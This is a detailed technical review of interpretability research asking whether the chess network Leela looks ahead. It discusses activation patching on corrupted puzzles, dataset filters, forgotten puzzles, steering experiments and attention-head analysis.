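A relative criterion makes the test possible, but results from forgotten and solved puzzles still aren't directly comparable. When a move has a probability of 5.8%, that is only what remains after late layers have suppressed it. Sandmann and colleagues find somewhat smaller effects in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones, which they attribute to the lower starting probability, since it leaves less for a patch to remove.

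### A position without a past

A corrupted position never arose in a game, so it lacks the seven earlier boards that the original Leela network takes as input. If the clean position's history were reused, the pawn on h6 would be on the current board and on none of the earlier ones, though no move could have put it there. The activations at h6 would then reflect this impossible change as well as the pawn itself, and a patch would copy both.

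Jenner and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- They filled the history with zeros, so that the network received blanks where the earlier boards should be.
- They repeated the current board, as though nobody had moved for several turns.
- They invented a legal sequence of moves leading to the position, without regard to whether the moves made sense.

The network's output hardly depended on the substitute in most positions, but in some it changed a lot, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Such changes undermine a patching experiment, which depends on the one changed square causing every difference between the two runs. An invented history is also risky because the opponent's last move can be a clue to what the opponent is threatening, and a meaningless last move may be a false clue.

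This is why Jenner and colleagues settled on the fine-tuned copy that needs no history. Cruz uses the same copy, and adapts the search for corruptions to positions with more than one good line. Strictly, the findings apply only to the copy, which may work differently from the original even though it plays equally well. Jenner and colleagues offer only informal evidence that the two work the same way. Some attention heads that they had interpreted before the fine-tuning still seemed to do the same job afterwards.

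### What a small network misses

The procedure relies on the assumption that if a change affects Leela but not the weak model, it does so through look-ahead. The filters establish only that the strong network responds to something the weak model doesn't, and a network with 280 times as many parameters has room for many more patterns as well as for look-ahead. In the forum post, Jenner and colleagues themselves make the weaker, accurate claim that the method is a way to find the components that explain why the strong model outperforms the weak one.

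The running example shows how a deeper pattern could pass every filter. In the discussion under the post, Jenner described a rule that a network might learn: when the king is in the corner and g8 is covered, the pawn on h7 is "effectively pinned", so it doesn't really protect g6. A network could apply this rule to the current board without representing the rook's later move. With the pawn added on h6, the h7 pawn is free to capture because the file stays closed behind it, so the rule no longer applies and the network drops the sacrifice. A weak model that never learned the rule plays as before. The h6 corruption would therefore pass the filters whether Leela looks ahead or uses the rule.

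The weak-model filter also works well only against some changes. It screens out those that add a reason to reject the first move, such as a pawn attacking g6, because even a small network responds to them. It is much less useful against changes that remove a reason to play the move, which is what a corruption does when it breaks a sophisticated pattern. The weak model gave the sacrifice a probability of at most 10% to begin with, so it was probably making little use of whatever recommends the move. Removing that reason can therefore lower the probability only slightly.

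A stronger screening model would narrow the gap. Researchers could repeat the search with progressively larger screening networks, each time accepting only changes that barely affect the screening network. If the effect at h4 survived, it would be harder to attribute to patterns that a medium-sized network can learn. But if the screening network were as strong as Leela, hardly any candidate would pass, because the same change would have to lower the right move's log-odds by at least 2.2 in Leela and by no more than 0.2 in the screening network.

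Leela's early layers could provide another screen. Sandmann and colleagues found a way to read the network's preferred move after each layer. In the running example, the sacrifice stays below 10% through layer 7 and becomes the top move only at layer 9. A change that leaves the early preferences alone but overturns the final choice must act through something the later layers compute. Those layers may still be recognizing patterns, but the screen would at least exclude the patterns that the network applies first.

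The procedure discards every change that leaves the first move good, so the changes it accepts usually disrupt both the pattern and the future line. Some of the discarded boards would be useful as control corruptions. For example, removing White's pawn from h3 changes the square next to h4 but leaves the rook's mate intact. If copying activations from that board to h4 also made the network less likely to play the sacrifice, the effect at h4 would not be specific to the mate.

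*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study of another chess transformer, shows why such controls are needed. It examines absolute pins, where a piece can't legally move because moving would expose its own king. Patching along a direction that represents pins changed the network's evaluation of positions. But two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on interpreting that change as a response to pins.

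### Cut-offs set by hand

Jenner and colleagues chose the filters and their cut-offs so that the corruptions seemed intuitively interesting, and they call the exact numbers somewhat arbitrary. They did not tune the filters or cut-offs on interpretability results. If they had adjusted the 0.2 limit until h4 stood out, the experiment would have been circular.

The independence is only partial, though. The researchers turned to subtle changes after patching experiments showed that these gave more useful results than random ones, meaning that a few squares stood out. That is a sensible way to develop a method, and it doesn't explain why the square that stands out should so often be the target of the 3rd move. But it does mean that the average effect describes positions and corruptions selected to make effects easy to locate, and it may be much larger than the effect of an ordinary change to an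 ordinary position.

Other researchers can measure how much the cut-offs matter, because Jenner and colleagues have released the script that generates the corruptions, the weak model and the unfiltered puzzles. The obvious check is to vary one limit at a time, for instance by allowing the weak model's log-odds to fall by 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.2, and see whether the gap between the 3rd move's target square and the other squares remains.

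## Choosing the positions on which to test

Jenner and colleagues got their patching results from positions they picked because they expected to find look-ahead there. Human players judge many positions by general principles, and a network could do the same, so the researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. Their conclusion applies only to the positions they selected, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

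Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Software extracts these puzzles from games between people, and in each one the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Lichess also supplies each puzzle's principal variation, which the experimenter needs in order to know which squares to patch. They used only puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves.

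### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Three filters removed most of the puzzles.

1. The weak model, Little Demon 2, must give the player's right moves a low probability.
2. Leela must give each of the player's right moves at least 50%.
3. The weak model must give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line has one obvious continuation.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or one in forty. Most of the others failed because the weak model could solve them.

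The first filter is meant to exclude moves that a small network finds from shallow patterns. Lichess publishes difficulty ratings based on people's attempts, but Jenner and colleagues preferred to measure what is difficult for a neural network. The resulting dataset contains only one puzzle in forty from a collection of positions that were already unusual, so we can't use an average over it to estimate how often look-ahead decides Leela's move in ordinary games. Jenner later wrote in a forum discussion that look-ahead quite plausibly accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

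The second filter helps the experimenter choose which squares to patch. If Leela misses the solution, the experimenter has no particular reason to expect the network to represent the best line. Leela might be following some other line, but the experimenter wouldn't know which one and so couldn't choose the squares. However, the filter also removes every puzzle in which Leela looks ahead correctly and then plays something else.

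The third filter is needed because the 3rd move in the line usually depends on the opponent's reply. If Black had two good answers to the knight sacrifice, no probe could reliably predict White's next move. But a reply that even a tiny network can find is easy for Leela, so the dataset hardly tests what happens when the opponent has more than one good reply.

Sources disagree about the cut-offs. The appendix to the 2024 paper allows the weak model at most 10% on the player's moves and requires at least 50% on the reply. Cruz gives 5% and 70% instead, as do Sandmann and colleagues, and both present these as the original study's criteria. Jenner also mentioned 5% in the forum discussion. With the stricter pair, Sandmann and colleagues obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, close to the original 22,500, although they used the network that takes game history. The published results therefore probably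 used the stricter values. Anyone repeating the selection should take the cut-offs from the script that Jenner and colleagues released for building the dataset, not the appendix.

A second discrepancy matters more for the interpretation. The appendix applies the weak model's limit to every move the player makes, while Sandmann and colleagues apply it only to the first. In the running example, the rook's move to h4 is mate in one by the time White can play it. If the weak model finds that mate but misses the sacrifice that prepares it, it lacks the connection between the two moves, which is what a test for look-ahead should isolate. If it misses both, it may not recognise this kind of mate, and Leela's advantage could come from better pattern recognition.

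### Why the filters favour sacrifices

In the running example, the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square, g6. These moves share a target square in 47% of the original puzzles but in 83% of those that passed the filters, so puzzles of this kind were about five and a half times as likely to pass as other puzzles.

When two moves in a puzzle share a square, it is usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues suspect that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak model. If so, filtering for difficulty also selects for sacrifices, though nobody intended it to.

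This matters because the effects in all of Jenner and colleagues' experiments are noticeably stronger when the two squares coincide. They guess that sacrifices may be "inherently 'more interesting' for Leela", or that some of the components they identified may specialise in sacrifices. If the second guess is right, the finding is considerably narrower, because Leela might use those components to follow up a sacrifice and rely on something else in other difficult positions.

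An average over the whole dataset can't show how much the effect differs between puzzles whose first two moves share a square, as in a sacrifice, and the other puzzles. In one invented case, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log-odds by 2.2 in the shared-square group and by 0.3 in the rest. In a second, it lowers them by 1.95 and 1.54. If 83% of the puzzles are in the shared-square group, both cases average 1.88, the figure that Jenner and colleagues report. With the original 47%, the averages would be 1.19 and 1.73. The published average is therefore compatible both with an effect that nearly vanishes outside the shared-square group and with one that hardly depends on the group. Jenner and colleagues also report the two groups separately in an appendix.

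### Labelling puzzles by their target squares

Cruz turned this split into a system. Write down the target square of each move in order, call the first one 1, and give a new number to each square that hasn't appeared before. The running example goes g6, g6, h4, so its label is 112. Four labels cover nearly all three-move puzzles:

| Label | What happens | What patching single squares can separate |
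|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | The 3rd move from the first two |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | All three moves |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | The 1st move from the other two |
| 111 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player recaptures | None of them |

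(The remaining combination, 121, hardly ever occurs, because the player's own piece is normally still standing on square 1.)

The labels matter for design as well as for sorting results, as the last column shows. In a 111 puzzle, the policy head also reads the present move from the 3rd move's target square, so a large effect on that square is not evidence of look-ahead. In a 122 puzzle, the patched square could hold information about the opponent's reply, the player's capture, or both. Each of the three squares belongs to a single move only in 123 puzzles, and the filters made these puzzles scarce.

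Cruz leaves out the source squares after checking that they do not significantly affect the patching results. The labels extend to longer lines, so 11223 describes a puzzle in which the opponent captures on the first square, the player moves to a second, the opponent captures there too, and the player makes the fifth move to a third. Jenner and colleagues grouped five-move puzzles such as 11234 with the three-move 112 puzzles, but Cruz separates them and analyses only groups of more than 50 puzzles.

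When the puzzles are sorted this way, patching the 3rd move's square has the smallest effect in 122, a larger effect in 123 and the largest in 112. The attention heads that matter for one label can also be nearly irrelevant for another. Pooling the results can hide these differences, making a mechanism look general when it matters only in one large group, or making a head look unimportant because the puzzles that depend on it are rare.

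The labels describe only where pieces land. A 112 puzzle may contain a sacrifice or an even trade, and it may end in mate or in the win of a pawn. Cruz adds a prefix for mate because mate also changes which heads respond. But each further distinction leaves fewer puzzles in each group. To study positions with two good lines, Cruz needed so many conditions that only 609 puzzles remained from a database of about four million.

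### A test on composed problems

A critic who had argued in a comment on Jenner's post that Leela recognises multi-move patterns tried a very different set of positions. The test compares Leela's choice of move with its estimated chance of winning. When Leela picks the first move of a mating combination, the estimate should be high if it has found the mate, but may stay low if the move is only a promising guess.

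The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. People compose such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those from ordinary games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 left. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White could mate in fewer than ten moves.

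Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Three further results seemed to count against look-ahead:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people and search programs find them harder.
- Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it missed, and among the solved ones it didn't depend on the depth of the mate.
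- When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even though White had a forced win and Leela had picked the move that starts it.

The critic conceded that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit these results, but held that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of Leela's success.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck. A move can look natural without the network having computed why it wins. To guard against this, he had excluded puzzles that the weak model solves from his own dataset. He predicted that on the composed problems, the weak model would give the right move a non-trivial probability, Leela would be less confident and would often get later moves wrong, and the patching effects would be smaller. He offered to test these predictions if the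 critic shared the problems.

The critic considered filtering problems with a weak model but decided against it, expecting the objection that this would be adversarial selection. Choosing problems that small networks fail makes it more likely that a larger network will fail them too. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Jenner and colleagues want to show that look-ahead exists somewhere in Leela, so they can legitimately search where shallow patterns fail. The critic wanted to show that look-ahead contributes little overall, and a filtered sample would be biased for that purpose. The composed problems are hardly a fair sample either, since their composers designed them to defeat intuition.

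The depth result is the weakest of the three. As the critic pointed out, composers of short mates have only a few moves with which to surprise the solver, so they tend to make the first one surprising. Longer mates can begin with a more natural move, which is easier for the network to guess even without looking ahead.

Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues also weaken the argument from the 40% estimate. They point out that the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow it, weighted by how likely the network is to play each move:

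win chance now = Σₘ P(*m*) × win chance after *m*

Suppose Leela gives the solution a 45% probability, rates the position after it as 90% won, and rates every other move as losing. The formula gives 0.45 × 0.90, or about 40%. An estimate of that size can come from a network that evaluates the winning position correctly but may not play the move leading to it. Sandmann and colleagues found that, on average, the formula was fairly close to the direct estimate on their puzzles. For puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though an earlier layer had found the solution, the direct estimate was 21.6% and the formula gave 23.0%. For solved puzzles, the figures were 63.0% and 70.4%.

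The gap between 63.0% and 21.6% is also much wider than the critic's gap between 40% and 30%. This is only weak support for Jenner's view that the composed problems differ in kind from the filtered puzzles, because the selection partly creates the gap. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network gave the right move a probability of at least 50%, and under the formula this directly raises the estimate.

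The result on material is harder to explain away. If Leela gave the winning move a substantial probability and rated the resulting position as won, its estimate for the current position shouldn't fall to zero because White has fewer pieces. But in one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues describe, the network gives a winning queen sacrifice a probability of 36% and puts the chance of winning after it at 99.3%, yet puts the current chance of winning at only 8.3%. By the formula, it should be at least 35%. Whatever raises the probability of the sacrifice in this puzzle is not reflected in the estimate of who is winning.

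By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jenner said he expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and he could not name an experiment for which he and the critic would clearly predict different results. The critic was arguing mainly against search and reasoning in a strong sense, which the 2024 paper doesn't claim to show.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

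Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so the importance of the 3rd move's square might appear tied to the network's success only because they excluded the failures. Sandmann and colleagues tested this with "forgotten" puzzles, in which the solution is the network's top move at some intermediate layer but not at the end.

To find test positions, the researchers needed to know what Leela would play if it stopped early. They ran the network up to a given layer, zeroed out everything the later layers would add, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and passed the result to the policy head. Repeating this for every layer gave them Leela's preferred move at each one.

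The other criteria resemble the original ones. The weak model must assign a probability of less than 5% to the first move and more than 70% to the reply. Leela must also assign more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played, which shows that it can carry out the combination after someone else has started it. These conditions left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, more than a third of the number that Leela solves under the same filters.

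A solution could lead at an intermediate layer just because it is a capture, since early layers tend to rank captures highly and 77.9% of the solutions are captures. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still leads after the last round of attention, just before the network's final processing step, so in most of these puzzles the preference for the solution lasts well past the early layers.

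Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the patching experiment. They kept the 7,460 of 8,648 puzzles that had a usable corruption, then dropped those in which the squares they wanted to compare coincided, for example when a later move landed on the first move's target. This left 5,597 puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log-odds of the solution more than did 95% of patches on random squares. They found it in 85.9% of the puzzles.

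That criterion is fairly easy to meet, since most random squares have little to do with the combination. A square that held only one precondition of the mate could also pass. But the result shows that the signature Jenner and colleagues found is not a by-product of selecting puzzles with the right final answer. The probe and the experiments on attention heads also gave broadly similar patterns in forgotten and solved puzzles.

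Something must then push the solution out of first place. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. To measure such a preference, Sandmann and colleagues took hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king or the threats the opponent is making. For each term *c* they computed how much each legal move changes it, and averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

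preference of layer ℓ for *c* = Σₘ P_ℓ(*m*) × (change in *c* caused by *m*)

Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To check that this shift causes the errors, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to compute the direction in the activations that strengthens a given preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The most effective version reduced the weight on opponent threats at layer 13, the next-to-last layer. With it, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions helped much less.

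Steering may do more than uncover solutions that look-ahead had already found. On the general set, it also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at *any* layer. Part of the gain may therefore come from making Leela more likely to sacrifice, which would help on puzzles because the right move is so often a sacrifice. Steering also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before, against 519 newly solved. A sharper test would use positions in which a sacrifice looks promising but fails. A steered network still guided by look-ahead should avoid those sacrifices, while one that has only become more likely to sacrifice should start playing them.

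The training target does not explain these mistakes either. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that produces Leela's training data and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the right move if these positions had come up in training. The researchers attribute the mistakes to caution that helps Leela in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

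### Inferring an algorithm from the chosen move

Leela may still have looked ahead when it plays the wrong move and gives a low estimate of winning, because both outputs come after the layers that can override look-ahead. In the forgotten puzzles, it always plays the wrong move, and its estimate of winning averages only 21.6%, below the 30% that the critic found for unsolved problems. But in most of these puzzles, the 3rd move's square affects the probability of the solution much as it does in solved ones.

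A correct first move is also weak evidence that the network looked ahead. Leela found the first move in half of the composed problems, and if Jenner is right, many of those were lucky guesses. Filtering the positions with a weak model makes lucky guesses less likely but can't rule them out.

Selecting puzzles that the network solves is neither necessary for finding the signature of look-ahead nor enough to guarantee look-ahead. Even the forgotten puzzles were selected for success, though less strictly, because some layer had to rank the solution first and Leela had to find the right continuation. The tests still lack positions in which no layer finds the solution and positions that the weak model also solves. If the 3rd move's square mattered just as much in puzzles that the weak model solves with its 390,000 parameters, the patching effect would be weaker evidence of look-ahead, since it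 might appear with any tactical pattern.

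## Patching one square at a time

Leela has 15 layers and the board has 64 squares, so a researcher can overwrite a single square's residual stream at 960 points in the network's pass over a puzzle. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of each patch. The results form a map of the board for every layer and show which squares the later layers depend on.

In the running example, the strongest effect in the early layers is at h6, where the corrupted board has its extra pawn. In the middle layers it is at h4, where the rook will give mate, and in the late layers it is at g6, where the knight lands on the current move. Averaged over the whole dataset, the strongest effect also moves from the corrupted square to the 3rd move's target and then to the 1st move's target.

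### Why h6 and g6 had to matter

Before the first layer, the clean and corrupted runs differ only at h6. Copying that square turns the clean run into the corrupted one and reproduces the whole fall in log-odds, while copying any other square changes nothing. (When the corruption moves a piece, two squares differ and each carries part of the change.)

After the last layer, the policy head scores the knight's move from f4 to g6 using only those two squares. Patching any other square at that point can lower the move's log-odds only by raising a rival move's score. Cruz found signs of this in the last layer, where the effect of patching the remaining squares jumps. The jump usually comes from the square where the network's preferred first move on the corrupted board would land. Patching that square copies over the rival's high score, so comparisons between squares are cleaner in the middle layers.

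*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar convergence in a newer Leela network, where the information that matters for a move gathers on its source and target squares over successive layers. In the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the target square matters much more than the source square for both the 1st and 3rd moves. They don't know why, since the policy head uses both squares.

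But attention can connect any two squares, so information about the pawn could have travelled from h6 to g6 in a single layer, without passing through h4. That is why Jenner and colleagues were surprised by the 3rd move's target but not by the other two squares.

The timing fits with information moving from h4 to g6. The 3rd move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target dominates after layer 12. When Sandmann and colleagues computed the network's move probabilities after each layer in this puzzle, the sacrifice had 16% after layer 10, 35% after layer 11 and 53% after layer 12.

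### The largest of 61 other squares

In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the two target squares. These maxima averaged 0.55, a drop that lowers a move's probability from 50% to only 37%.

This baseline is strict, because the largest of 61 numbers is usually well above a typical one. Suppose the effects of the other squares were independent and followed an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The expected maximum of *n* such effects is

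mean effect × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For 61 squares the bracket is about 4.7, so an average maximum of 0.55 would correspond to an average effect of 0.12 per square. The real effects surely follow some other distribution, but the direction of the bias is the same. The 3rd move's target, a single square fixed in advance, has a larger effect than a competitor chosen afterwards for having the largest effect among the other squares.

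The baseline also helps against the objection that any square near the action would matter as much. In each puzzle it uses the most important other square, which might be the enemy king's or a defender's. But a square can only qualify if the corruption changed its activations. White's control of g8 is essential to the mate in the running example, but it is the same on both boards, so patching g8 may show almost nothing. The corruption on h6 was chosen because it spoils the combination, which it does by spoiling the rook's move to h4. The 3rd move's target therefore has an advantage over squares that matter just as much for the mate.

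The effect also varies widely between puzzles. Jenner and colleagues give a margin of 0.04 for the average of 1.88, equal to two standard errors. If all 22,500 puzzles went into the average, the standard deviation between puzzles is about 0.02 × √22,500 = 3, and with half as many puzzles it would still be about 2. Both figures are larger than the average. This fits their remark in the forum post that the effect appears in "a striking fraction" of puzzles but not in all of them.

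In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues add that their results also hold for Leela's estimate of who is winning. The part of the network that produces this estimate combines all 64 squares and doesn't score moves, so patching h4 can't affect the estimate by making a rival move to h4 more attractive. This result is hardly independent evidence, however, because the estimate and the move scores depend on the same 15 layers.

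### The replication on solved and forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12,080 puzzles that Leela solves and on 5,597 forgotten puzzles. In both sets, the 3rd move's target has an outsized effect in the middle to late layers. In the forgotten puzzles, this effect fades after layer 11 as the 1st move's target takes over.

The replication also removes a doubt about the 2024 result, which came from the fine-tuned copy of Leela and might have depended on the fine-tuning. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network and gave it each corrupted board with the clean position's history. To check that the mismatch between board and history wasn't responsible for the result, they also tried filling the history with copies of the current board and using the fine-tuned network, and found the same pattern each time.

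Effects are smaller in forgotten puzzles partly because the solution starts with a low probability. Log-odds have no lower limit in principle, but the network rarely pushes them very low. In the running example, even the worst legal moves have a probability of about 0.14% in the final output. A move that falls to that level loses 6.6 in log-odds if it starts at 50%, but only 3.8 if it starts at 5.8%.

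The choice of corruptions also affects the results. Sandmann and colleagues accepted a corruption for a forgotten puzzle if it lowered the solution's log-odds by at least 1.0, but required a drop of at least 2.2 for solved puzzles. Patching any one square tends to have a smaller effect when the corruption is weaker.

#### Overlapping squares

Both studies exclude puzzles in which the squares to be compared coincide. If the corruption in the running example had put a pawn on h4 itself, patching h4 before the first layer would reproduce the entire fall in log-odds, whether or not the network looks ahead. The same problem arises in 111 puzzles, in which the 3rd move lands on the 1st move's target. In both cases, the experimenter would mistake an effect that the architecture guarantees for evidence of look-ahead.

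Among puzzles with a usable corruption, Sandmann and colleagues excluded 42% of the solved ones and 25% of the forgotten ones. The remaining puzzles make a better test because information about the corruption has to travel before it can affect the 3rd move's target. But the results don't cover lines in which the player recaptures on the square of the first move.

#### A maximum on both sides

Sandmann and colleagues made one change to the comparison that favours look-ahead. They grouped the 3rd move's target with the targets of all later moves in the principal variation, including the opponent's, and took the largest effect in the group. This group can contain up to three squares in a five-move line and up to five in a seven-move line.

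Under the same exponential assumption as before, taking the largest of three effects raises the expected value by a factor of 1.8, and taking the largest of five raises it by a factor of 2.3. The factor for the other squares is still higher, at about 4.7. Most of the original puzzles have only three moves, so the group contains a single square and taking the maximum has no effect. The change is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the curve for later moves doesn't show how much the 3rd move contributes on its own.

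### The 5th and 7th moves

Cruz patched the target of each later move separately. Patching the 5th move's target has a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles, but the size of the effect depends on how the last three moves share squares. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares, and C is always the patched square, the target of the player's last move.

| Last three moves | What happens | Five-move example | Effect of patching C |
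|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | The opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there | 11233 | Barely visible |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |

The 3rd move follows the same order in three-move puzzles. Cruz infers that the network may handle the 3rd and 5th moves similarly, responding to how moves relate to each other rather than how far ahead they are. If Leela had only memorised many separate combinations, there would be no obvious reason for the same order to appear at both distances. But the order doesn't always hold. When two more moves follow, the 3rd move's target has about the same effect in 12223, 12334 and 11223.

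The weak effect of patching C in ACC lines is hard to explain if Leela simply stores each future move on its target square. The opponent and then the player will move to C, so we might expect patching it to do more damage than usual. The weak effect is also hard to explain by present tactical importance, since a square where both sides are about to capture or move is important. Perhaps the player's capture is so natural that the network can work it out again from other squares, but nobody has tested this.

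For the 7th move, Cruz assembled about 2,200 puzzles with looser filters, which let the weak model give the first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer required the opponent's reply to be obvious. Patching the 7th move's target has a small effect that varies between groups. ACC lines again show the weakest effect, but ABC and AAC lines are about equal, and the order holds only between puzzles whose earlier moves follow the same pattern. In 1123456 puzzles, a probe for the 7th move's target is only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

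A weak effect could also come from the corruptions. The procedure requires a corruption to make the first move bad, but not to affect the 7th move specifically. If the corruption refutes the line at the 3rd move, the network can reject the first move without using the 7th. Likewise, if the 5th move wins a piece, the network may not need the 7th to choose the first. To measure how far Leela looks ahead, a researcher would need corruptions that leave the first six moves sound and spoil only the 7th, in puzzles where the first move is wrong without the 7th.

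### The opponent's missing reply

If Leela works through a line move by move, the opponent's reply should also matter. In the running example, Black captures on g6, the same square White's knight moved to, so patching that square can't separate the effects of the two moves. When the reply lands on a different square, Jenner and colleagues find no comparable effect from patching that square. Cruz also finds no group in which a separate 2nd or 4th move has a significant direct effect.

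Cruz's probes nevertheless recover the targets of both sides' moves in 12345 puzzles with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. The 4th move is harder to decode than the 5th, even though the player's 5th move would normally depend on the opponent's 4th. Jenner and colleagues also mention an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not study it systematically.

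The null result may have occurred because the puzzles were chosen to have obvious replies. If even a tiny network can find the reply, Leela may compute it early and pass it on before the patch, or recompute it from other squares afterwards.

Jenner and colleagues also suggest that suppressing the opponent's best reply needn't make the first move look worse. The logic is that of any two-player game. White's first move is worth only as much as the position after Black's best answer:

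value of 1st move = min over replies *r* of value(*r*)

Removing the reply that gives this minimum can only raise the value or leave it unchanged. If the network failed to account for Black's capture on g6, for example, the knight move would seem to lose no material. Removing White's best later move can only lower the value or leave it unchanged, because White picks the maximum. The effect of removing Black's reply explains why patching its square doesn't reduce the log-odds of the right move. By itself, though, it would lead us to expect an increase, and Cruz, who plots the opponent's squares separately, reports no significant effect.

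The corruption may be a simpler explanation. Black answers the sacrifice by taking on g6 whether or not there is a pawn on h6. If a corruption leaves the reply unchanged, a patch may have nothing to alter. To test for the reply, a researcher should choose puzzles in which the reply has its own target square, and corruptions that make a different reply best.

Finally, the network may store the reply in several places. A probe can succeed by reading one copy, but patching that copy will have little effect if later layers can use another. Cruz acknowledges that patching may miss these distributed effects. Patching pairs or small groups of squares together could reveal them, provided that the corruption changes the reply.

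Until someone runs such tests, the null result is weak evidence against look-ahead. It still leaves a gap in the account, because the effect of patching the 3rd move's square doesn't show that Leela reaches that move by working through the opponent's reply.

### A future move or an important square

The effect at h4 could also come from a feature of the present board, such as a mark for promising attacking squares. Leela's newer relative marks squares in this way. Lin and colleagues broke its computation into many small features, each active on particular squares. One feature in layer 8 is active on squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check, even if the piece needs two moves to get there and up to two other pieces stand in the way. In their sample, 98.3% of this feature's activations fitted that rule. Other features are active on squares where the enemy queen threatens mate,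 or from which the player's own queen or rook can give check.

A similar feature for the player's own rook would be active at h4 on the clean board. The added pawn on h6 puts a second piece in the way. The rule still allows this, so a feature that followed the rule exactly might not change. But a feature that weakened with each piece in the way would change, and copying its weaker value to h4 could make the sacrifice less likely. The patching result would then look the same as if h4 stored the rook's future move.

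Cruz leaves open whether the results reflect planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Patching can at least test a simpler version of pattern matching, in which h4's activations encode only facts about the square's surroundings. The test needs a corruption that changes the line but not those facts. Adding a black pawn on f7 would work, because it lets Black keep the h-file closed without changing the rook's path to h4 or the pieces on the h-file. Copying h4's activations from this board should have little effect if they encode only local facts, but should make the sacrifice much less likely if they encode the coming mate. A pattern that included f7 could also produce the larger effect, but it would have to cover much more than the area around h4.

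The weak-model filter would probably discard this corruption because it makes the first move bad for an obvious reason. That flaw matters less here, since the researcher patches only the activations at h4 and leaves the clean ones at g6 in place.

Across a whole dataset, researchers could compare the 3rd move's target with a matched square in the same position. Both squares should be reachable by the same piece, have equal numbers of attackers and defenders, and offer the same chance to give check, but only the target should be in the principal variation. The corruption should also change the activations at both squares by similar amounts. If patching the target still had a much larger effect, the square's tactical importance in the current position would no longer be a good explanation for that effect. The existing comparisons, with the strongest of all other squares or with a random square,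 don't control for these properties.

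## Patching attention heads and cutting single attention links

Patching h4 shows that later layers depend on the numbers stored there, but not how those numbers affect the knight's move. Since the policy head reads that move from f4 and g6 alone, attention heads must carry the information to one of those squares. Researchers can look for the head that does this, cut its link between h4 and that square, and check whether the network chooses a worse move.

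For each receiving square *q*, a head computes 64 weights, one for each sending square *k*, which add up to 1. It then mixes what the sending squares offer in those proportions:

output at *q* = Σₖ *A*(*q*, *k*) · **v**ₖ

Here *A*(*q*, *k*) is the attention entry, and **v**ₖ is a vector of 32 numbers that the head computes from the residual stream at *k*. Setting *A*(g6, h4) to zero removes what g6 receives from h4 through this head and leaves the head's other links unchanged.

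### Scanning all 360 heads

Jenner and colleagues began with a coarser test. For each of the 360 heads, they copied the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and measured the fall in the log-odds of the right move. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

Cruz repeated the scan separately for each pattern of target squares. Among three-move puzzles, the largest average effect was a 0.73 drop in log-odds, for L12H12 in 112 puzzles such as the running example. A drop of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. Patching the 3rd move's target square had lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. The two averages come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap suggests that L12H12 carries only part of the information the network uses from that square.

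The head's layer also fits, since the largest patching effect shifts from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's at about that depth.

The scan doesn't show which of the head's 4,096 links matters. Looking at individual puzzles, Jenner's team noticed that the entry for the 1st move's target square reading from the 3rd move's target square was often large. In the running example, this is g6 reading from h4. This entry is the head's largest in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% for an entry picked at random. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move's square to an earlier move's square.

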